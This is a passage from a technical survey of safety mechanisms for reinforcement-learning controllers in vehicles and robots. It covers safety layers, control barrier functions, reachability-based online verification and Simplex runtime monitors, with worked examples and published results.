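Dalal and colleagues wanted to prevent violations during training as well as afterwards, on physical systems such as robots, vehicles and data-centre cooling units. Their layer limits a measured quantity, which they call a safety signal. For a car, this might be the sideways distance from the centre of its lane. A neural network takes the state $s$ and outputs a sensitivity $g(s)$, with one entry for each component of the action $a$. The predicted signal at the next step is

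$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^\top a$$

The sensitivity can depend on the state in a complicated way, but in any given state the prediction is linear in the action. If the policy proposes $a_\pi$ and the limit is $C$, the layer solves a small quadratic program:

$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\lVert a-a_\pi\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(s)+g(s)^\top a\le C$$

With one active constraint, the solution is

$$a^*=a_\pi-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\left[\frac{c(s)+g(s)^\top a_\pi-C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right]_+$$

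Suppose the signal is 0.8, the limit is 1, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the policy proposes an action of 1. The predicted signal is 1.2, which exceeds the limit by 0.2. Dividing 0.2 by $0.4^2$ gives $\lambda=1.25$. The layer therefore subtracts $1.25\times0.4=0.5$ from the proposed action and executes 0.5, which lowers the predicted signal to the limit of 1.

If the action has two components with sensitivities 0.4 and 0.2, and the policy proposes 1 for each, the layer changes them to 0.2 and 0.6. It changes the first component more because that component has a larger effect on the signal. The calculation takes three lines of code.

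With several constraints, the formula computes $\lambda$ for each and corrects only for the constraint with the largest value. This is correct if at most one constraint is active, which Dalal and colleagues consider a reasonable assumption when only one obstacle is closest. The assumption may not hold for a car between a lorry and a crash barrier, because steering away from one brings it closer to the other. Dalal and colleagues suggest treating the smaller of two distances as a single signal, but they tried this only in their simplest task.

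### How far the learned constraint can be trusted

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. For each task, they collected 1,000 episodes of random actions and trained a network with only ten hidden neurons to predict the signals. They then trained the policy with the layer in place, ten times per task, and it never violated a constraint.

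Penalising the policy for coming near a wall still left a significant share of episodes ending in a violation, at all six widths tested for the penalised zone. In the spaceship tasks, only the policy with the safety layer learned to reach the target. Without the layer, the spaceship kept hitting a wall, which ended the episode before it could earn any reward.

But the layer enforces the constraint on the learned prediction, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that prediction is. If the true sensitivity in the first example is 0.5 instead of 0.4, the corrected action raises the signal to 1.05 and breaks the limit. A low average error doesn't ensure that the layer works well. When Dalal and colleagues collected data by holding one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted the signals more accurately but the layer worked less well. They concluded that the data had to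 cover a wide variety of actions. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, class the method as probabilistic because such methods can occasionally let an unsafe action through.

The linear formula is also weak for cars because it predicts that an action of zero leaves the signal unchanged. That is right if the action sets the ball's velocity but wrong if it sets a car's acceleration. A car coasting at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry loses 2 metres of gap every tenth of a second, yet the layer would not correct an acceleration of zero until the gap had fallen below the limit.

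Dalal and colleagues allow for inertia by placing the limit inside the real boundary. In a corridor 1 unit wide, the layer started to correct the spaceship 0.05 units from each wall. A car at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs a margin of at least 25 metres, and at twice that speed it needs at least 100 metres. A fixed margin is therefore either too short at high speed or longer than necessary at low speed.

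The formula also does not include the limits of the controls. If the signal has reached 1.1, the sensitivity is 0.05 and the policy proposes zero, the formula returns an action of −2, even if the brakes only allow −1.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function can include the car's speed in the constraint, so the correction starts earlier when the car is moving faster. It is a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative on safe states, with a condition on the controls that keeps it non-negative. A common form of the condition is

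$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\kappa h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The safety reserve $h$ may shrink, but more slowly the less of it remains. If the condition always holds, $h$ stays at or above $h(0)e^{-\kappa t}$ and never becomes negative.

Suppose a car must stay at least 1.2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. With a gap $D$ and speeds $v$ for the car and $v_l$ for the lead vehicle, the barrier function is

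$$h=D-1.2\,v$$

The gap changes at the rate $v_l-v$, so if the car's acceleration is $a$, then $\dot h=v_l-v-1.2a$. Substituting this into the condition gives the highest permitted acceleration:

$$a\ \le\ \frac{v_l-v+\kappa\,(D-1.2v)}{1.2}$$

For example, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second behind a lorry moving at a constant 15, with $\kappa=1$ per second. At a gap of 30 metres, $h$ is 6 and the car may accelerate at up to about 0.8 metres per second squared. At 27 metres, $h$ is 3 and the car must brake at about 1.7 metres per second squared or harder. The filter applies the policy's acceleration if it is below the limit, and otherwise applies the limit.

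The rate $\kappa$ determines how early the filter intervenes. At the 30-metre gap, a rate of 0.5 would already require braking at 1.7 metres per second squared, while a rate of 2 would allow acceleration of up to 5.8. A high rate leaves the policy more freedom but can lead to harder braking later.

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) uses the same kind of function with a time gap of 1.8 seconds and examines the effect of uncertainty in the road's slope. For small slopes, its result implies that the gap eventually falls short by at most $1.8\,g/\kappa$ times the error in the slope angle, where $g$ here is gravitational acceleration. With $\kappa=1$ and an error of 0.05 radians, roughly a 5% gradient, the shortfall is at most about 0.9 metres, which a designer can add to the required gap.

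Small violations can also occur because the condition must be met continuously, but a computer keeps each command fixed until the next update. Suppose a car at 15 metres per second is exactly 18 metres behind a lorry at 18 metres per second. The condition permits an acceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, but if the car holds it for a tenth of a second, the gap ends up 1.25 centimetres too short.

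The proof does not show whether the designer chose a sensible $h$. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) makes the time gap proportional to speed, so that $h=D-1.8v^2$. Taken literally in metres and seconds, this requires a gap of 871 metres at the target speed of 22 metres per second, compared with about 40 metres for a constant gap of 1.8 seconds, so a filter could satisfy the condition and still be useless in traffic.

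### When the brakes cannot satisfy the condition

Limited braking can leave the program without a solution. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a stationary lorry. With a required time gap of 1.2 seconds and $\kappa=1$, $h$ is 6, so the state counts as safe, but the condition requires braking at 11.7 metres per second squared. If the car can brake at no more than 8, no permitted action satisfies the condition, although the car can still stop in 25 metres. On a wet road that limits braking to 4, it hits the lorry at 12.6 metres per second.

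The function $D-1.2v$ is therefore not a valid barrier for a car with limited brakes, because some states with $h\ge0$ lead to a crash whatever the car does. One repair is to build the braking limits into $h$. If the car can brake at $b$ and the lead vehicle brakes at no more than $b_l$, let

$$h=D-\frac{v^2}{2b}+\frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}$$

When the car brakes at $b$, its own speed cancels out of $\dot h$, leaving $v_l+v_la_l/b_l$, where $a_l$ is the lead vehicle's acceleration. This cannot be negative as long as $a_l\ge-b_l$. Full braking therefore always satisfies the condition, so the filter is recursively feasible. Strauss and Mitsch verified the same inequality for RSS, and it likewise requires that $b$ be no greater than $b_l$.

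A barrier based only on the gap, $h=D$, has a different problem. Its rate of change, $v_l-v$, does not contain the acceleration, so the condition does not directly limit the car's next command. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) covers extensions for this case and for limited controls. The usual extension applies the condition twice. In car following, the first application requires a time to collision of at least $1/\kappa$. With $\kappa=1$, this allows a car travelling at 20 metres per second to be 20 metres from a stationary lorry, but the second application then requires braking at 20 metres per second squared, which no ordinary car can achieve.

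*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) combines safety conditions and performance objectives in one quadratic program, so a car can give up its target speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. The paper demonstrates this on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping with limited controls. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) addresses control limits that change over time, also for cruise control.

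A fallback is still needed if the remaining conditions conflict. *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (2023) simulates a chain of five cars in which the fourth must keep a set distance from the third without colliding with the fifth. If the program cannot meet both demands, a backup controller moves the car away from the danger and then returns control to the learned policy.

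### Barrier functions around learned policies

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) combined reinforcement learning with a barrier-function filter and tested the method on a pendulum and on car following. As Krasowski and colleagues describe it, an extra neural network learns to predict the filter's correction, and the method adds this prediction to the policy's action before the filter checks it. The shifted action is often already safe, so there is often no quadratic program to solve, and the filter still corrects the action when the network is wrong. In both tasks, the policy learned faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

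The method needs a known barrier function, which Krasowski and colleagues say is hard to find, especially with moving obstacles, so researchers also try to learn one. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) learns a function of both the state and the action that can be used without a model of the system's motion. But a learned $h$ has the same weakness as the safety layer. If a network overestimates $h$ by 3 metres in the car-following example, a 27-metre gap counts as 30 metres, and the car can accelerate when it should brake.

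Barrier functions can guide training as well as filter the finished policy's actions. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) takes this approach for connected and automated vehicles. The filter must still keep running after training, as a shield does.

A filter can also work with a large end-to-end model without retraining it. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested this on a simulated robot arm controlled by a model that turns images and instructions into motion. The filter treats every object except the one the arm is reaching for as an obstacle, and stops the arm if it finds no safe action. Across twelve groups of tasks, the arm collided in 48.5% to 95% of episodes without the filter and in 6.5% to 45.5% with it.

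Those remaining collisions show how much a filter depends on its inputs and on which parts of the robot it protects. Park and colleagues protected only the end of the arm and estimated the obstacles' positions from camera images. In one group of tasks with moving obstacles, the robot collided in 90.5% of episodes with a simpler filter that used only the obstacles' starting positions, and in 90% with no filter. When the filter updated the positions at every step, the rate fell to 30.5%.

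### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to keep a policy from executing unsafe actions. Masking limits the policy's choice to safe actions, as preemptive shielding does. Replacement, as in post-posed shielding, swaps an unsafe action for a random safe action or one from a fail-safe controller. Projection, which both safety layers and barrier filters use, picks the safe action nearest to the one the policy chose.

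The methods lead to different driving even when they agree on which actions are safe. Suppose accelerating is unsafe, and a policy brakes with probability 20%, holds its speed with probability 30% and accelerates with probability 50%. The table shows the probability that each action is executed.

| Method | Brake | Hold speed |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 40% | 60% |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 45% | 55% |
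| Replacement by a fail-safe controller that brakes | 70% | 30% |
| Projection | 20% | 80% |

Masking preserves the policy's relative preferences between safe actions, whereas projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that projection often left a much smaller set of safe actions at the next step, and that a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave almost none.

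Masking is easy with a short list of actions but difficult with continuous controls. Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the full range of actions to a safe range with the same centre. If a car can choose accelerations from −8 to 2 metres per second squared and must brake at 1.7 or harder, that safe range runs only from −4.3 to −1.7. The car could then no longer brake at full strength, even though that would be safe.

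They compared the methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The table gives the average reward over 30 quadrotor episodes after training; values closer to zero are better. The percentages show how often the safety mechanism changed the policy's action. TD3, like PPO, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 |
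|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Random replacement | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| Fail-safe replacement | −0.27 (27%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.26 (5%) |
| Projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Without correction, PPO with continuous actions and TD3 had violation rates of 94% and 95%. None of the corrected policies had any violations. Random replacement gave the best average result across the five algorithms tested, but no method was best for every algorithm. PPO with discrete actions earned more reward without correction than with it, and had no violations in its 30 uncorrected episodes.

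Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement partly because projection often failed in practice. Small numerical errors could make the quadratic program unsolvable, and the system then had to fall back on an earlier solution or a fail-safe controller. But their tasks involved no other agents, and the bounded disturbances in the quadrotor task are much simpler than traffic. In one of the driving studies they review, the policy trained slightly faster with masking than with projection in adaptive cruise control. In another, the policy reached the goal less often with masking, possibly because masking offered it only three actions.

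### How a policy comes to rely on the correction

Training with a projection may not teach the policy to avoid proposing unsafe actions. In the first safety-layer example, proposals of 0.6 and 10 both become 0.5, so they earn the same reward. A shield has the same problem if it credits rejected actions with the reward of their replacements.

With several controls, the effect appears in the derivative of the corrected action with respect to the proposed one. When one constraint is active and the layer treats $g$ as fixed for the current state, this derivative is

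$$\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial a_\pi}=I-\frac{g\,g^\top}{g^\top g}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying this matrix by $g$ gives zero. Training can still improve the action along the edge of the safe set, but it gets no information about how far the proposal lies beyond the edge.

Leaving the projection out of the gradient calculation can also cause problems, because training then credits the proposed action with a result that a different action produced. Gros and colleagues, cited by Krasowski and colleagues, argue that policy gradient methods must include the projection in the gradient to learn stably. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, needs no such change if it credits the result to the proposed action. Krasowski and colleagues say it is unclear whether correcting the gradient is necessary in practice or whether penalising unsafe proposals is enough.

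In the quadrotor tests, a constant penalty was enough to reduce interventions from 41% of steps to 1% for PPO with discrete actions and fail-safe replacement. It also improved the reward from −0.34 to −0.19. For SAC, another standard algorithm, the penalty reduced interventions by projection only from 52% of steps to 49%.

Crediting the reward to the executed action made PPO rely much more on the correction. With continuous actions and random replacement, the trained policy proposed unsafe actions in 86% of steps, compared with 23% when training credited the proposed action. PPO assumes that the current policy chose the actions in its training data, which is false when the safety mechanism replaces them. Without the correction, the 86% policy would almost immediately make the quadrotor execute an unsafe action. The same could happen if the program fails to find a solution and no fallback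 takes over.

A policy can become less reliant on its safety layer as it trains. Dalal and colleagues recorded a spaceship during training and observed that the policy gradually learned the layer's evasive manoeuvres, so the layer had to intervene less often. The final intervention rate is worth reporting alongside the number of violations, because a policy that never crashes may have learned to drive safely or may depend on constant correction.

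Training the policy without the correction and adding it afterwards causes the opposite mismatch. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) points out that the policy then chooses poorly because it expects its actions to take effect unchanged. If the safety mechanism intervenes only at the last moment, the system can oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck. For example, a car behind a parked van might repeatedly start to pull out before the filter pulls it back.

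Jin and colleagues' method simulates the policy together with its corrections several steps ahead before choosing an action. In small grid worlds, even a short look-ahead could be enough to find the best route. They argue that the method finds the best policy under the correction, but they assume a complete model and unchanging surroundings, so the argument does not carry over directly to traffic.

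Correcting individual commands can also interrupt a manoeuvre that the car needs to complete. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an end-to-end driving model on 16 simulated routes, with a runtime component that looked for conflicts between the instructed and actual direction of travel. The component never detected a conflict, but it also limited the control commands, which cut short evasive manoeuvres and lowered the driving score. It was not a barrier filter, and it did not model whether the car could still avoid an obstacle after its steering or braking had been limited.

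## Reachable sets and verified fail-safe manoeuvres

Checking a whole planned path avoids interrupting a manoeuvre halfway, but it requires predicting where other road users could be over the next few seconds. Set-based prediction computes every position each of them could reach under stated limits on their motion, instead of forecasting a single path. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) used such sets to check an automated vehicle's plans while it was driving, and demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

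### Every position within the limits

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second and may brake at up to 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at up to 3. Until it could have stopped, the distance it has covered after $t$ seconds lies between

$$20t-4t^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad 20t+1.5t^2$$

After one second the vehicle is between 16 and 21.5 metres ahead of its starting point, and after two seconds between 24 and 46. After three seconds it is between 25 metres, where it would have stopped, and 73.5 metres. The interval widens from 5.5 to 22 to 48.5 metres.

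This growth makes a car drive cautiously. Suppose the car plans to merge between two such vehicles that are 60 metres apart. The gap stays at 60 metres if both keep their speed, but the front vehicle may brake while the rear one accelerates, so the stretch of road that is certain to be free shrinks to 38 metres after two seconds and 11.5 after three. Nothing is left after 3.4 seconds, so any plan that keeps the car in the gap for longer than that fails the check.

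Traffic rules make the reachable sets smaller. If the rear vehicle obeys a speed limit of 22 metres per second, almost 20 metres remain free after three seconds. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, argues that a prediction should contain every physically possible movement that the traffic rules allow. If the prediction ignored the rules, a car could not pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road, because that vehicle might swerve into its lane at any moment. A prediction of only the most likely movements would let the car pass, but it could miss what the other driver actually does.

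The program starts from every position and speed that another road user could have, given the sensor readings. It computes everywhere that road user could go within simple limits on speed and acceleration, adds the road user's dimensions, and removes movements that break traffic rules. If engineers have not formalised a rule, the set is larger than necessary, so the car drives more cautiously but no less safely. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) also includes road users who might be hidden from the sensors.

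A car is "legally safe" if it cannot collide with anyone who behaves legally. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff say that RSS, unlike legal safety, cannot give strong guarantees because it assumes that others follow common-sense rules. But legal safety also depends on an assumption, that others obey the law. Both guarantees are therefore conditional on how others behave, and they differ in which behaviour they allow for.

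### The verification cycle

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) presents a safety layer that uses these predictions. Any planner, learned or not, can supply the intended trajectory. The layer checks the first part of that trajectory and computes a fail-safe manoeuvre that continues from there and stops the car where stopping is permitted, which excludes the middle of a junction. The car may execute the new plan only if neither part collides with the predicted sets and the calculation finishes in time. Otherwise it continues with the last verified plan, including the fail-safe manoeuvre at its end.

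Suppose the car is following the lorry at 20 metres per second, 13 metres behind. Both can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the planner proposes holding the car's speed for five seconds. The full plan fails because the car would cover 100 metres, and the lorry might stop only 38 metres ahead of the car's present position. But the car only needs to commit to the 0.6 seconds until the next plan, as in the published experiments. It would cover 12 metres in that time and could then stop in another 25, a total of 37 metres, so that part of the plan passes with one metre to spare.

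If the lorry brakes at full strength, the car's next plan to hold speed fails verification. The car then carries out the stop attached to its previous plan and comes to rest a metre behind the lorry. The smallest gap that would have passed verification is 12 metres, which is also the RSS distance for these braking rates, assuming a response time of 0.6 seconds and no acceleration during that time.

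Pek and Althoff prove by induction that the cycle keeps the car safe:

- The car begins at a standstill, where staying put is its fail-safe manoeuvre.
- Suppose it is now following a verified plan. If the next plan passes, the car switches to it and again has a complete manoeuvre that ends in a safe state.
- If the next plan fails, the old one is still safe, because the earlier prediction already included everything that others could legally have done since. In both cases, the car enters the following cycle with a verified plan.

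A late calculation therefore delays the car without making it less safe. This matters because the computing time varies with the number of road users nearby. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff first compute a quick, conservative result from a coarse model, then refine it if time remains.

### Braking or swerving

A fail-safe manoeuvre doesn't have to end at a standstill. Pek and Althoff also accept a final state from which the car can always continue safely, either because it is far enough behind the vehicle ahead to brake or because it can still swerve into the next lane. Ignoring the vehicles' lengths, the distance needed to swerve around a stationary obstacle is

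$$v\left(\sqrt{\frac{2d}{a_{\text{lat}}}}+\delta\right)$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $d$ the sideways distance to the next lane, $a_{\text{lat}}$ the highest sideways acceleration and $\delta$ the reaction time of the steering. With $d=3.5$ metres, a limit of 8 metres per second squared for both braking and swerving, and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car at 30 metres per second needs 65 metres to stop but only 37 to swerve. At 10 metres per second, it needs about 9 metres to stop and 12 to swerve. Swerving is thus most useful at high speed, provided that the next lane is free for every predicted movement of the vehicles in it.

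The program tries braking first, because passengers prefer it in an emergency. If braking is not enough, it plans a swerve with limited braking, since the tyres cannot deliver full braking and full steering at once. It computes the lengthwise motion and then the sideways motion as two convex optimisation problems, which a computer can solve quickly without getting stuck in a poor local solution. Solving them separately may miss a manoeuvre that closely combines braking and steering, in which case the car uses its previous fail-safe manoeuvre.

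Pek and Althoff's method starts the fail-safe manoeuvre at the last moment when a safe escape still exists, so that the safety layer intervenes as late as possible. In the following example, where a lorry is 30 metres ahead, that moment is 1.5 seconds away.

### Tests in recorded traffic and on the road

Pek and colleagues tested the cycle on urban traffic recorded from a BMW 7 Series. In one scene the car had to turn left across a cyclist's path and in front of oncoming vehicles. The layer could not verify the turn before the cyclist had passed, so the fail-safe manoeuvre held the car back at the junction. Once the cyclist had passed, the layer verified the turn and the car completed it ahead of the oncoming traffic.

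In another test, the planner ignored all other road users, to imitate a reinforcement learning policy that had not yet learned to avoid collisions. The car still executed only verified plans, and this did not make it slow in either of the two scenes. In the left-turn scene, it braked at up to 6 metres per second squared and stood still for less than two seconds. In the second scene, with a pedestrian crossing the road, it alternated between intended and fail-safe trajectories but averaged 6.36 metres per second, compared with 6.09 for the ordinary planner.

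In the pedestrian scene, a man on the pavement was looking at his phone. Crossing in front of traffic would be illegal, so the researchers relaxed the rules used to predict his movements to include that possibility. The layer depended on this choice to have a suitable stop ready when he stepped out.

Verification took 177 milliseconds on average, well within the 0.6-second cycle. But the researchers ran it on the recordings, so the people in the scenes could not react to what the car did. Pek and Althoff ran their version on a real BMW, and some of their tests used random steering and acceleration commands as the intended motion. Koschi reports road tests with jaywalking pedestrians and taxis that braked suddenly. These tests show that the method can run in a moving vehicle, but they are too few to measure a crash rate.

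### A learned policy on the motorway

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff trained policies to choose between changing lane to the left, changing lane to the right and staying in lane. For each option, the safety layer generates possible trajectories up to 2.7 seconds long, adds full braking at the end and checks them against the predicted sets. It masks any option for which no trajectory passes. If no options are left, a verified cruise controller keeps the car in its lane at a safe distance.

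The traffic came from 5.1 hours of recordings on German motorways. In each scenario, the researchers replaced one real vehicle with the simulated car and set the real vehicle's final position as the goal. They trained one network with a memory of earlier time steps (an LSTM) and one without. The table shows the results on scenarios not used in training, excluding collisions that other vehicles caused.

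| Policy | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| With memory, no verification | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| With memory, verified | 0% | 87.5% |
| Without memory, no verification | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Without memory, verified | 0% | 75.4% |

Each scenario lasts about 12.5 seconds, so a collision rate of 1% means roughly one collision every 20 minutes of driving. Verification removed these collisions but made the car miss its goal more often, especially in dense traffic, where the predicted sets leave little free space. Average speeds stayed close to those of the human drivers.

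The car could keep up partly because the researchers assumed strong brakes. Their safe-distance formula uses a maximum deceleration of 11.5 metres per second squared for every vehicle and a reaction time of 0.32 seconds, which gives a gap of less than 10 metres at 30 metres per second. The proof would not apply on a road too wet for such braking.

Verification also made training slower. An average training step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112, mainly because the layer had to generate and check trajectories for every option rather than only the chosen one. The verified policies needed only a third as many steps, but total training time still rose about 16-fold.

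The policies trained with verification had not learned to avoid danger by themselves, and without the verification layer they collided in 23% and 27% of the test scenarios. Policies trained without verification did better when the researchers added the layer afterwards. They had no collisions and reached the goal in 87% of scenarios. In this task, at least, a developer could train a policy quickly in simulation without verification, then add the layer before the car went on the road.

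### The cost of caution at junctions

Junctions were much harder. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, used recordings from three junctions in Aachen. Every 0.4 seconds the policy could choose a lane, a direction at the junction and one of seven accelerations. One check covered distances and lane changes, and another kept the car out of any part of the junction that another vehicle might reach at the same time. Each plan ended with the car either coming to a full stop or accelerating out of the junction and then stopping.

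The table gives the share of test scenarios in which the car reached its goal, with the collision rate in brackets.

| Checks in use | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane check only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Junction check only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

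The car avoided causing any collisions only when both checks were used together, but it then reached its goal in fewer than a third of the scenarios. The lane check alone helped the policy at two of the junctions, probably because the policy had fewer bad options to explore, but not at Heckstraße. The researchers left out a fourth, more complex junction because the verified car mostly stopped there.

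They blame the low success rate mainly on conservative settings, and expect traffic rules to help. The junction check did not use right of way, so a vehicle that had to wait could still block the car's path. Pek and colleagues included right of way, and their car completed its left turn. The urban experiment was also easier than real traffic because it had no pedestrians or cyclists, no hidden vehicles and no errors in the measured positions.

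Both policies chose from a list of options, which the layer could check one by one. With continuous controls, it helps to keep the action as a variable in the reachable set. Suppose the car's position in metres after one second is $20+a/2+w$, where $a$ is its acceleration and $w$ is an unknown error of at most half a metre. To stay behind a line at 19 metres whatever the error, the car needs $a\le-3$. Merging all possible accelerations and errors into one interval would show that some actions cross the line, but not which ones. Polynomial zonotopes, which are sets described by polynomials whose variables range between −1 and 1, can preserve this dependence on the action for more complicated motion.

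### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The verification cycle searches for one fixed manoeuvre that is safe whatever other road users do. Sometimes no such manoeuvre exists, but the car could still stay safe by reacting, for instance by braking if a crossing van speeds up and driving on if it slows down. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds all the states from which the car can stay safe, including those where it must react to others.

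It treats driving as a game against the worst possible disturbance, which can include the movements of other road users. Let $h(s)$ again be positive when the car violates a safety condition, and let $f(s,a,w)$ be the next state after action $a$ and disturbance $w$. Starting with $V_0=h$, the program repeats

$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max\Bigl\{h(s),\ \min_a\max_w V_k\bigl(f(s,a,w)\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

The method adds a worst-case disturbance to the value function used in reachability-constrained reinforcement learning. If $V_k(s)$ is zero or less, the car can avoid a violation for $k$ steps under any disturbance. The calculation resembles the shield's game, but with continuous states. As the time step approaches zero, the formula becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

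A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If a stationary lorry is $D$ metres ahead, the car has no room to swerve, and $h=-D$, then the long-run value is $25-D$. The value is −1 at 26 metres, where the car can stop one metre short of the lorry, and 1 at 24 metres, where a crash is unavoidable.

In most traffic situations no such simple formula exists, and the program has to store the value at points on a grid. With 100 points per variable, car following needs a million values, because it has three variables (the gap and the two speeds). Two vehicles moving in a plane have five variables (their relative position and heading, and both speeds) and need ten billion values. A third vehicle adds four more variables, which multiplies the number of values by 100 million. Set-based prediction avoids this growth by computing a separate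 set for each road user, but it misses escapes that depend on how the others behave.

A neural network can approximate the value function without a grid, but safety then depends on the network's errors, as it does with a learned barrier function. A designer could add a margin for the largest error, but would first have to bound that error in every relevant state, including states missing from the training data. Jin and colleagues similarly write that, in changing surroundings, checking a finished policy in every state can often give only probabilistic guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation, and they prefer to check the policy's actions while it is running.

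## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers in real vehicles

The verification cycle and the RSS filter are both versions of an older design, the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. It lets engineers use a controller they can't verify, as long as a simpler one can always take over in time.

### Three components and a switching condition

Simplex has an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module. The advanced controller does the normal driving and can be a neural network. The baseline controller drives cautiously and is simple enough to verify, like a program that keeps the car in its lane and brakes to a stop. The decision module checks each command from the advanced controller and gives control to the baseline controller when necessary.

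As with the RSS filter, the safety argument covers only the switch and the simple controller, so a company can retrain its network without repeating the proof.

Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the car safe. The decision module may accept a command $a$ in state $s$ only if

$$f(s,a,w)\in\mathcal R\quad\text{for every }w\in W$$

where $f$ gives the state at the next check and $W$ contains everything that other road users and the road surface might do before then. If the condition fails, the baseline controller takes over while the car is still in $\mathcal R$.

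The condition applies to the next state because a command can take the car from a safe state to an unsafe one. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, the baseline controller can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the decision module checks every tenth of a second. At a gap of 25.5 metres the car can still stop, since it needs 25. If the module lets the network accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the gap at the next check is 23.5 metres and the car needs almost 26. Even if the baseline controller then brakes as its designers verified, the car hits the lorry at 6 metres per second. To prevent this, the module has to reject the acceleration at any gap below 27.8 metres.

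### Switching too late and too often

Many monitors use a simpler trigger, such as braking when the time to collision falls below two seconds. If the obstacle is stationary, a car travelling at speed $v$ starts braking at a distance of $2v$ and needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop, where $b$ is its braking rate. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can therefore stop in time from speeds up to 32 metres per second. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, this limit falls to 16 metres per second. At 5 metres per second on a dry road, the monitor brakes 10 metres from the obstacle, although the car could stop in less than 2.

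Li and colleagues added such a two-second trigger to a version of LMDrive, an end-to-end model that takes text instructions. Its driving score fell from 32.5 to 22.0 out of 100, and the share of each route it completed fell from 45% to 34%. The car kept braking unnecessarily and setting off again until the simulator ended the drive as blocked. Its infraction score, which is 1 for a drive without violations, also fell from 0.75 to 0.66, so the extra braking did not make the driving safer.

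Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, compared monitors that check a car's current state with one that predicts the consequences of its commands. They gave a simulated car faulty commands that made it skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or use up its travel budget. A current-state monitor detected the problem in 41% of 108 runs and triggered the fallback about 30 times per run, but the car completed only 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. With the predictive monitor, which rejected commands predicted to break a rule, the car completed 73% of its missions, with about five fallbacks per run.

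These results concern missions, and a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety did not affect them. The look-ahead monitor also predicted what would happen if the car kept following the proposed command. It did not check that the fallback would still work afterwards, which the Simplex condition requires.

The decision module also needs a rule for giving control back. If it did so as soon as the state looked safe, the two controllers could alternate several times a second. To prevent this, Li and colleagues' monitor for conflicting directions keeps the baseline controller in charge for at least a second.

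### Splitting a safety requirement

Simplex fits a procedure in ISO 26262 called decomposition. The standard's integrity levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding. QM means ordinary quality management is enough. A large neural network is poorly suited to ASIL D because the standard's methods rely on engineers tracing each requirement through the design to the code.

Decomposition lets developers split an ASIL D requirement between two independent elements. The two levels can be D and QM, C and A, or B and B. When one element performs the normal function and the other is its safety mechanism, the mechanism should get the higher level. For a requirement not to drive into the vehicle ahead, the learned planner could therefore be rated QM and a checker with authority over the brakes rated ASIL D. These ratings are written QM(D) and D(D), with the original level in parentheses.

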